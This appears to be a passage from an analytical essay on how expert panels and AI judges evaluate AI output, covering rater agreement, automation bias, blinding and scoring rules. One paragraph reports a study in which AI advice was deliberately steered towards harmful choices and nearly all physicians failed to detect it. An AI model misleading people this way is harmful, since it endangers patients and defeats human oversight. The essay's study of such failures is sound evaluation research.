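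Experts' errors correlate because people who trained in the same departments learn the same rules of thumb, and people who read the same literature pick up its mistakes. If an influential paper reports a false result, ten specialists who know it well may all reject a correct hypothesis that contradicts it. An eleventh specialist from the same field would probably do the same. Someone from a neighbouring field may know less about the question and still improve the panel's average judgment, because their errors have different causes.

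Consulting the same AI assistant can make each expert more accurate but the panel's average less accurate. Suppose ten experts have independent errors with variance σ². They all consult one assistant, whose error has the same variance and is independent of theirs, and each expert gives the assistant's view a weight of 40% in their final answer. Each expert's error variance falls to 0.36σ² + 0.16σ² = 0.52σ². But the 0.16σ² comes from the assistant's error, which they all share, so their errors now correlate at about 0.31. The variance of the panel's average rises from 0.10σ² to about 0.20σ², which a convenor would miss by checking each panellist separately. With these weights, the panel's average improves only if the assistant's error variance is below 0.4σ².

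### How far experts agree about AI output

Measured agreement among experts on AI output varies widely, and some of the lowest is in mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or addiction. The psychiatrists scored eight aspects of each answer from 1 to 5. They worked from written descriptions of every score, had a 90-minute training session, and didn't know which model had produced which answer.

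The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09, for how clearly the answer set out the AI's limits, to 0.30, for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Over all eight aspects together, the ICC was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of the three.

Much of this disagreement arose because the experts consistently applied different standards. On the aspect with the lowest ICC, one psychiatrist gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those that a colleague scored 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which neither of them would consider the right score.

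Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different clinical philosophies that averaging cannot reconcile. That seems right about what an AI ought to tell a vulnerable person. But the single score also covered the factual question of whether the answer contained the reminder, and the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on that if asked separately.

The low ICCs also exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The psychiatrists' scores typically deviated from their average by about half a point, from 0.46 for answers about ADHD to 0.60 for answers about suicidal thoughts or hallucinations. On the two scales for potential harm, one psychiatrist's mean score was above 4.7 out of 5. When nearly every answer gets a similar score, the ICC can be low even if raters differ only slightly, much as kappa is low for referees who pass almost everything.

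*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found much better agreement on a similar task. Clinicians helped write criteria for judging AI answers to people with symptoms of psychosis, and human raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. The raters were apparently not specialists, since the paper lists employing domain experts as future work. People can therefore agree well by following clear criteria. Their agreement is then evidence that the criteria are clear, but whether the criteria are good depends on the clinicians who helped write them.

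Agreement on office work falls in between. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks such as drafting legal documents or building financial forecasts. Experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by professionals and AI on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Each grade was 1 if the expert preferred the AI's work, 0 if the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts, calculated as 1 minus the difference between their grades, averaged 70.8%.

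Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable for grades of this kind, but a rough correction for chance is still informative. If experts never declared a tie and preferred each side half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and 70.8% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. Experts agreed most on work by the weaker models, which they could more easily tell apart from human work and were less likely to prefer. Some of that extra agreement is probably chance, because two experts who nearly always prefer the human's work will rarely disagree.

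A kappa near 0.4 is weak support for the verdict on any one piece of work. A model's overall score is more reliable because it averages nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, so independent disagreements largely cancel out. If the experts share a preference for attractive formatting, averaging would not remove its effect on the score.

### AI judges compared with human panels

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models as judges, usually validating them by measuring their agreement with people. OpenAI trained an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less than experts agreed with each other. The same rough correction for chance gives a kappa of 0.31 for the grader and 0.42 for the experts, so the gap is larger than it looks. The grader, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-5, agreed less with experts when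 it graded capable OpenAI models.

A project in Rwanda shows how much can go wrong outside the settings in which developers usually test AI. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* describes its human panel, six senior clinicians who rated answers to clinical questions from local clinicians and five AI models. They rated 506 answers, some in English and some in Kinyarwanda, and earned about $9 for each. A later comparison tested AI judges against experts on 11 criteria. Even the best judges matched the experts on only four of them, according to Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*

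Some of the AI judges in Rwanda were consistently too harsh and others too lenient, and they did considerably worse in Kinyarwanda. They also missed demographic biases that local doctors spotted. Averaging several AI judges could offset harshness with leniency, but it can't reveal a problem that they all missed.

Rouillard and colleagues got more encouraging results from public hospital cases in South Africa. Panels of two specialists read 300 cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each, which they used as the reference to score 330 diagnoses by AI models or the treating doctors. Other panels re-scored 30 of the AI diagnoses. An "LLM jury" of three AI models (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, and the jury's score was the models' average. The jury and the re-scoring panels saw the original panel's diagnosis and reasoning but not the full case.

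The weighted kappa for the quality of the diagnosis was 0.41 between the original and re-scoring panels and 0.44 between the original panels and the jury. For patient safety, the figures were 0.32 and 0.33. The jury therefore agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But with only 30 re-scored diagnoses, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 is 0.09 to 0.66, so doctors may agree with each other much more or much less than the jury agreed with them.

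The jury also scored diagnoses 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the original panels on a five-point scale. Rouillard and colleagues removed this difference by fitting the jury's scores to the panels' scores. This is easy when the difference is consistent, but it treats the panels' scores as correct, and a developer must measure the difference again for each new task. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), for example, AI judges gave inflated scores on mental-health conversations.

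AI judges agree much more closely with people when the task is tightly defined. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement (kappa 0.85) between an AI judge and physicians when both sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, an AI judge using a validated scoring guide for summaries of medical records reached an ICC of 0.82 with human raters. By contrast, in the survey by Bao and colleagues, AI judges' ratings of hypotheses correlated only weakly with the scientists'. The comparison is loose because the statistics and models differ, but a convenor should not assume that an AI judge validated on summaries will also judge new ideas well.

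Using AI judges can also change the work being judged. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for images and told some of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions. Those who were told this wrote longer captions, but the captions were of lower quality for their length, whether students or an AI graded them. Agreement measured on work written for human readers may therefore not hold for work whose writers know an AI will judge it.

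### What to infer when the judges agree

Agreement between judges should raise confidence more when they reach their answers independently. Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. If one judge copies the other, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. If one copies the other on a random half of the questions and answers the rest independently, their shared answers are right about 86% of the time.

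King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used both human and AI judges to compare AI peer reviews with human ones. They took 134 human reviews of 124 draft papers from a Harvard service that pays its reviewers well, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each draft. Inside Higher Ed reported that GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, preferred the AI review in 100% of pairs. Three former editors of leading journals ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

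An AI judge that never prefers the human review may have found a real advantage, or it may be responding to a trait all AI reviews share, such as their style. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge preferred AI writing. They also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate. The editors' verdict also matters because people and AI models probably share fewer errors than two AI models do.

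But ten pairs is a small sample. If AI reviews were better in only 70% of all pairs, they would still win at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. The judges also weren't fully independent, since the editors and the AI judge used the same criteria. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that an AI generated the dimensions used to compare the reviews, and that these weren't checked against dimensions drawn up by people. He also cites strong indications that the editors were not specialists in the papers' subjects. A non-specialist can tell whether a review is clear and thorough, but may not notice that its main objection is mistaken.

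The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, accepts that AI does reliably better on the measures used but thinks King and Worthington's paper claims too much. This seems fair, since the agreement between editors and AI is decent evidence that AI reviews are better by the service's own criteria, but weaker evidence that they would improve the papers more, which King and Worthington did not measure.

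Agreement among AI models alone deserves less weight. In the South African study, the three models agreed with each other more than they agreed with the doctors, and more than the doctors agreed among themselves. The models' scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.76. If their errors correlated as strongly, the three models would count as only 1.2 to 1.4 independent judges. That estimate may be too low, because accurate judges' scores also correlate when they all give high scores to good diagnoses.

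The models' worst errors give more direct evidence that they do not err independently. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when the original panel considered a diagnosis potentially harmful but another judge scored its safety at least three points higher. The three models' rates were 3.2%, 5.3% and 7.4%, which correspond to 3, 5 and 7 errors on about 95 harmful diagnoses. Two or more models made the same error on five diagnoses, whereas fewer than one would be expected if they erred independently. The jury, which averages the three models, had a rate of 4.2%, so it did no better than o3 alone. The re-scoring panels' rate was higher, at 16.7%, but it is based only on the harmful diagnoses in a set of 30.

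The doctors made at least one of the "errors" themselves. The original panel had marked a diagnosis as unsafe because it seemed to omit tuberculosis, but tuberculosis was on the list. When machines agree with each other and contradict people, the people may be wrong, and only examining the case can show who is right.

The study of reviewers by Kim and colleagues suggests using AI judges alongside human ones when the AIs' errors overlap. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, judging whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, and pairs of human reviewers on only 3%. An editor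 with one human review may therefore gain a lot by adding an AI review, but a second AI review will probably add less than another human review.

A convenor can also use disagreement between people and machines to decide which cases scarce experts should review. Rouillard and colleagues chose 54% of their 300 cases because every AI model they tested had scored poorly against the treating doctors' diagnosis. Specialist panels rejected that diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, and did so more often when the models' safety scores against it were lower. But choosing cases by disagreement misses those in which doctors and machines make the same mistake, so a convenor should also include a random sample of cases on which they agree.

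## Biases in judging a machine's conclusions

Panellists usually see an AI system's conclusion before they reach their own, and they often know that an AI produced it. Either can bias them, and the two biases may shift their judgments in opposite directions.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an answer because a machine gave it. Many people consider a court's decision less fair if an algorithm made it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on this reaction, with 7,651 participants. Experts can also be too dismissive. In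 *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, 2025), experienced tutors often overrode an AI's correct suggestions, though the reason may have been confidence in their own judgement rather than distrust of the machine.

Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's judgment toward a number or answer one has already seen, whoever supplied it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. It can raise or lower a panellist's rating of an AI system, depending on whether the panellist expected the system to be right.

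A convenor who removes one bias without measuring the other can make a panel less accurate. Suppose a panellist has to estimate the probability that an AI-generated hypothesis is true, and the evidence supports 40%. The AI's report gives 80%, and anchoring pulls the panellist halfway there, to 60%. The panellist also distrusts AI and takes off 15 points, which leaves 45%. This is only 5 points too high because the two biases nearly cancel. If the convenor hides the fact that an AI wrote the report, the panellist no longer takes off the 15 points and answers 60%, which is 20 points too high. If the convenor hides only the 80%, the panellist answers 25%, which is 15 points too low.

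### Teachers correcting a wrong grade

Automation bias and anchoring both draw people towards a machine's answer, but only automation bias depends on knowing that the answer came from a machine. An experimenter can therefore separate them by showing everyone the same answer and varying whether it is labelled as a machine's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. They preregistered the experiment, publicly recording their plan in advance.

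Each teacher saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list marking every answer as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. About half the teachers read that the suggestion came from a colleague, and the others read that it came from an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair grade.

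In the harsh version, teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade when the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 points when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. Without adjustment the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%, so the effect is probably real but its size depends somewhat on the analysis.

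The label made no significant difference in the lenient version, where the average gap was 1.94 points for a colleague's suggestion and 1.82 for an AI's. That estimate is much less precise, with a confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.4, so on its own it can't rule out an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them. Teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the suggestion was harsh, and there is no sign that they did so when it was lenient.

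The wrong suggested grade seems to have mattered far more than the label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had suggested it, their final grades were 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the correct grade, which they could work out from the list in front of them. Goulas and colleagues attribute this gap to anchoring. But no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the teachers' ordinary grading habits. Some teachers commented that they take illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances into account, which may make them reluctant to give anyone 2 out of 10.

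Why teachers deferred to the harsh AI is less clear. After grading, they rated the supposed grader's ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47% (the shares overlap). Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI looks competent, but this is hard to reconcile with the teachers rating the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The teachers may also have chosen ratings that justified the grade they had just given.

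Teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students at all, so people can dislike a machine's involvement and still defer to it. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Physicians given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

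Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the unaltered cases were unaffected, the difference on the three altered cases was about 28 points. Physicians given only error-free advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the others. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

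The trial shows that the advice influenced the physicians, but not all of the 14-point difference is harm from bad advice. If physicians scored 75% without AI, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice, the two groups would differ by 30 points, but 15 of those points would be help that the second group never received. Measuring the harm and the help separately would take a third group working without AI.

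*Augmentation or erosion?* reports much larger effects in an earlier experiment with 27 radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues showed them 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists would presumably have scored much higher than 19.8% if they had ignored the suggestions, so the wrong suggestions probably caused most of their errors on those mammograms.

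Finnveden proposed testing people with an AI set up to mislead them, and a 2026 experiment came close to that. In it, 225 physicians read neurocritical care cases with AI advice. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that the physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the researchers had steered the advice towards harm, and in 2.0% when they had not. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

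### Bias and failure to detect

A panellist with no bias in favour of machines can still accept a wrong conclusion because they can't find the mistake. The Greek teachers had the correct answers in front of them, so an inability to spot mistakes doesn't explain why the label changed their grades. The physicians may have deferred too readily, or they may have checked the advice carefully and missed the error.

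A referee who rejects proofs too readily or too rarely needs a different remedy from one who can't tell sound proofs from flawed ones. Suppose a referee reads 50 sound proofs and 50 flawed ones, and rejects 20 of the flawed proofs and 5 of the sound ones, for 65 correct verdicts. After a convenor warns the referee not to trust AI, the referee rejects 30 flawed proofs and 15 sound ones, which is still 65 correct verdicts. The warning made the referee stricter without improving their ability to tell sound proofs from flawed ones. A convenor needs the rejection rates for both kinds of proof to tell whether a referee has become more accurate or only stricter.

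Good results from a person working with an AI can also hide the person's failure to detect the AI's errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people who talked to an AI model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggest that many participants answered if they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. For example, someone who knows the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% right. If the AI is right 75% of the time on every type of question, deferring to it on the unknown ones raises the person's score to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%. The pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone, although the person never catches an error on a question they couldn't already answer. The pair no longer outperforms the AI once the AI knows everything the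 person does.

Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. The participants saw GPT-4's answers and could check them online. Researching an answer made them more confident in it even when it was wrong. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its claims, but these gave no overall advantage. The participants were not experts in these subjects, and specialists should do better in their own field. But a panellist judging a conclusion that spans several fields may also lack expertise in some of them.

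### The errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers missed most errors in scientific papers even before AI began writing papers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a trial, published in 2008, in which researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found about three of the nine major errors.

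In 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 AI models the same test. Interia GeekWeek reported that the human reviewers had found 27% of the planted errors and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. The weakest model found more than half. Because a model might have memorised the old papers, the team also planted the same types of error in 58 clinical trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training ended. The best result on these trials, without internet access, was 99%.

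Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who found a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting the paper could reasonably stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair for this reason, since a model keeps looking. The models could also draw on guidelines for running clinical trials that were not yet in general use in 2008. These objections cast doubt on the size of the gap, but they don't establish that people would have closed it. The reviewers found about three major errors on average, which suggests that many did continue after the first. A fairer test would ask current specialists for a complete list and pay them for their time.

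A model that criticised everything would find every planted error, so the number of false alarms matters too. The models reported problems in 14–29% of control cases, where the team had changed nothing, though some of those reports may have been right. The models also criticised unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went beyond the results, and published papers can have this fault.

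AI models also graded the reviews. Gomenyuk (2026) writes in *Large language models detected methodological errors in clinical studies better than people*, a Russian news report, that Fable 5 and Opus 5 compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it. Both graders and the winning model come from Anthropic. The fixed key leaves little room for favouritism, but a grader must still decide whether a vague criticism counts as finding the error.

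The effect of a 27% detection rate on a panel's judgment depends on how many errors a conclusion contains. If a reviewer has a 27% chance of finding each of nine errors, independently, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.73⁹, or about 94%. That may be enough to reject a bad paper. If a proof has a single fatal gap, the same reviewer would miss it 73% of the time. Three such reviewers working independently would find the gap 61% of the time, and less often if they tend to overlook the same things.

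Panellists who are each given an AI reviewer may not use it well. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), teams tried to reproduce the results of published research. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage and was associated with finding fewer major errors. One possible explanation is automation bias, in which researchers search less carefully once a machine has searched. A convenor can guard against this by asking panellists for their own lists of errors before showing them the AI's.

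### Why fluent work is hard to judge

First Proof's referees saw solutions that were meticulous on routine steps and thin on the hardest ones. Such solutions are difficult to judge partly because a human mathematician who handles the definitions and standard arguments carefully has usually understood the problem, so an experienced referee can reasonably check the rest a little less closely. An AI system can write the standard parts well whether or not it has solved the difficult one, so the same habit can lead the referee to accept a flawed solution.

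Detail also takes up a referee's attention. A referee who divides five hours evenly among the twenty steps of a proof will spend 15 minutes on the step that decides whether it works. If the proof is brief at that step, the argument may be missing, or it may have been left out because it is easy, as mathematicians often do, so the referee has to try to fill it in. A referee who succeeds may credit the AI with an argument it didn't have, and one who fails still doesn't know whether the statement is false or merely hard to prove, as happened with the unsupported "fact" in ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8.

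NEJM Clinician uses "fluency trap" for a similar danger in medicine, where AI models produce errors that sound plausible. The worry is reasonable, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. An experimenter could test this by writing polished and rough versions of the same flawed argument, randomly assigning each referee one version, and comparing how many referees find the flaw in each.

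### What blinding removes

Blinding means hiding from panellists who or what produced the work they judge. It addresses biases that depend on knowing the source, including algorithm aversion, extra deference to machines, and loyalty to a particular company. King and Worthington cite a study in which two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors didn't know which reviews came from AI, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Had they known, their ratings could have reflected enthusiasm for AI or aversion to it.

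Removing the label would have helped the Greek teachers much less, because in the harsh version more than four fifths of the gap under the AI label also appeared under the human label. Blinding also doesn't help anyone find errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that the researchers behind the 2008 trial had removed author names and other identifying details. The reviewers still missed most of the errors.

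Panellists may also guess whether a human or an AI wrote a conclusion. AI models have recognisable habits of style, and the poor citation that First Proof found can reveal their work too. A referee who knew about the poor citation and received a mixture of human and AI proofs would suspect that AI had written any proof with missing references. First Proof avoided part of the problem because its referees graded only AI work.

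How much bias survives depends on how well panellists guess. Suppose half the work comes from AI, and panellists take L points off anything they believe an AI wrote. If they guess the source correctly with probability g, they penalise a share g of the AI work and a share 1 − g of the human work. On average, the AI work loses more than the human work by:

gL − (1 − g)L = (2g − 1)L

If the guesses are no better than chance, g is 0.5 and the difference is zero. If panellists guess correctly 80% of the time, 60% of the original penalty remains. A convenor can estimate g by asking panellists to guess the source after they have submitted their verdicts. This estimate can be too high, because panellists who think poorly of AI may guess "AI" for any work they have marked down. If the AI work really is worse, they will then guess well without having recognised its source.

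Rewriting all the work in one style, as King and Worthington did with their human reviews, removes some of the clues. It also changes what the panel is judging, because the rewriter may repair an error or add one, and panellists can no longer assess how clearly the original was written. Missing citations are even harder to disguise, because a convenor who supplied them would hide a fault that the panel should report.

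Blinding also withholds information that a good judge would use. Fewer than half of the solutions in First Proof's June test passed. It would have been reasonable, and not algorithm aversion, for a referee who knew this to assume before reading a similar solution that it was probably wrong. The same assumption would have been too pessimistic for the much stronger version of ProofCouncil that First Proof tested in October. Whether distrust of a machine is a bias depends on the machine's record, which can change within months.

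Some researchers have therefore tried giving people more information about the source instead of less. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average of ratings from three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

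The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers had planted the errors and other AI models had no particular reason to share them. When an AI makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material are more likely to make it too, so the physician may see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

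Even perfect blinding leaves the conclusion visible, so it doesn't prevent anchoring, confirmation bias or the preference for ideas like one's own that Bao and colleagues found among scientists. For a diagnosis or a forecast, a convenor can hide the AI's answer until panellists have recorded their own, but panellists must read a proof to referee it. Recording an answer first also doesn't stop the AI's answer from swaying people. Recchia and colleagues' participants gave a probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its wrong answers. But the record lets a convenor measure how far each panellist moved towards the AI's answer and, once the truth is known, whether they moved further when the AI was right.

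## Scoring rules that reward honest probabilities

Once panellists have recorded probabilities, a convenor can pay them by how close they came to the truth, using a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. Some natural formulas pay panellists more for reporting something they don't believe. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

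Suppose an AI system has produced a proof, and a computer check next month will settle whether it is correct. One panellist believes the probability that it is correct is 0.7. The convenor wants the panellist to report 0.7, regardless of any benefit from sounding more or less certain.

### The quadratic score

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a 2026 set of course slides, credits the first scoring rule to Brier, who published it in 1950. Many people call it the Brier score. If x is 1 when the proof is correct and 0 when it isn't, a panellist who reports q gets a loss of (x − q)², and smaller losses are better. A panellist who believes p but reports q therefore expects a loss of:

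p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The panellist's report has no effect on the first term, p(1 − p). The second term is the square of the difference between the reported probability q and the panellist's actual probability p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the panellist does best only by reporting p.

A panellist who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.25, an increase of 0.04, which is the square of the 0.2 exaggeration. If the convenor offers a bonus of $100 × (1 − loss), the panellist expects $79 for reporting 0.7 and $75 for reporting 0.9. Exaggerating by 0.1 lowers the expected bonus by only $1. Many people would give up even $4 to look decisive, or to please a convenor who hopes the proof is right.

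The score gives panellists a stronger reason to investigate. A panellist whose probability is 0.5 expects a loss of 0.25. If a day's work would move that probability to either 0.1 or 0.9, the expected loss would fall to 0.09, and the reduction of 0.16 is worth $16 to them.

### Logarithmic and linear scores

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the panellist gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it penalises false certainty much more than the quadratic score does. With natural logarithms, a panellist who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 lowers their expected score by 0.15, and one who believes 0.9 but reports 0.99 lowers it by almost as much, 0.14. Under the quadratic score, the expected penalty for the second exaggeration is only 0.008, a fifth of the penalty for the first. A convenor who needs to distinguish a 1% risk of error from a 10% risk may therefore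 prefer the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic scoring rule gives a panellist who reports a probability of 0 for something that happens a score of minus infinity, which no payment scheme can match. The convenor can restrict reports to between 1% and 99%, but then nobody can report a risk of one in a thousand.

A linear score encourages panellists to exaggerate, though it looks simpler and fairer because each percentage point of error lowers the score by the same amount. A panellist who reports probability q scores q if the proof is correct and 1 − q if it isn't. One who believes the probability is 0.7 therefore expects 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Anyone whose belief is above one half does best to report 1, and anyone below it does best to report 0, so the convenor gets yes-or-no votes instead of probabilities.

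The table shows the payments for a panellist who believes 0.7, with a maximum bonus of $100.

| Report | Quadratic, proof correct | Quadratic, proof wrong | Quadratic, expected | Linear, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $75 | $50 |
| 0.7 | $91 | $51 | $79 | $58 |
| 0.9 | $99 | $19 | $75 | $66 |
| 1.0 | $100 | $0 | $70 | $70 |

People don't always exploit a scoring rule that pays more for dishonest reports. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel used a linear score with 60 people and did not tell them which report paid best. When the true probability was 60%, about 90% of individuals and every team of two reported it correctly. An expert who answers dozens of questions for larger sums has more reason to work out that an honest report earns less.

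### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

The honesty proof assumes that panellists want the highest expected payment. A risk-averse panellist will accept a lower expected payment to avoid a bad result. Under the quadratic score, a report of 0.5 always pays $75, while an honest 0.7 could pay only $51. If a panellist's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, the best report for a belief of 0.7 is about 0.65. A more cautious panellist would report a number closer to 0.5.

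One remedy is to keep the payments small, since people are less cautious about small sums. Another is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize, an idea that *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) develops. A panellist who reports 0.7 gets a 91% chance of the prize if the proof is correct and a 51% chance if it isn't. If the panellist believes 0.7, the overall chance is 79%. Since the panellist can only win or not win, even a very cautious person should want the highest chance of winning, which comes from reporting honestly.

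*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to this rule as the theory predicts. About 60 students in each version of the experiment were told the chance that a red urn had been selected rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and only had to report it back. All read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning $8. In one version, the screen also showed, for every possible answer, the chance of winning if the red urn had been selected and if the blue one had.

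Students who saw these figures gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. The figures made almost no difference when the true chance was 50%. When it was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, they raised the rate of false reports from 20.3% to 52.8%, and most of the additional false reports were shifted towards 50%.

The figures themselves may explain why. If the true chance of red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time with the red urn and 36% with the blue one. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. Because red is four times as likely as blue, this lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but it looks like an improvement to someone who compares only the 5-point loss with the 15-point gain. The difference is so small that people won't quickly learn from experience to avoid the mistake. In another version, students learned their chances of winning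 only from feedback after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

A panel with this bias would understate how much its members differ. Danz and colleagues also repeated an earlier study of how confident men and women were of winning a contest. Without the payment figures, men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women did, after accounting for performance. With the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

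### Replies to the Pittsburgh experiment

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but provides little evidence of whether new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test 140 people at a conference but ended up with eight.

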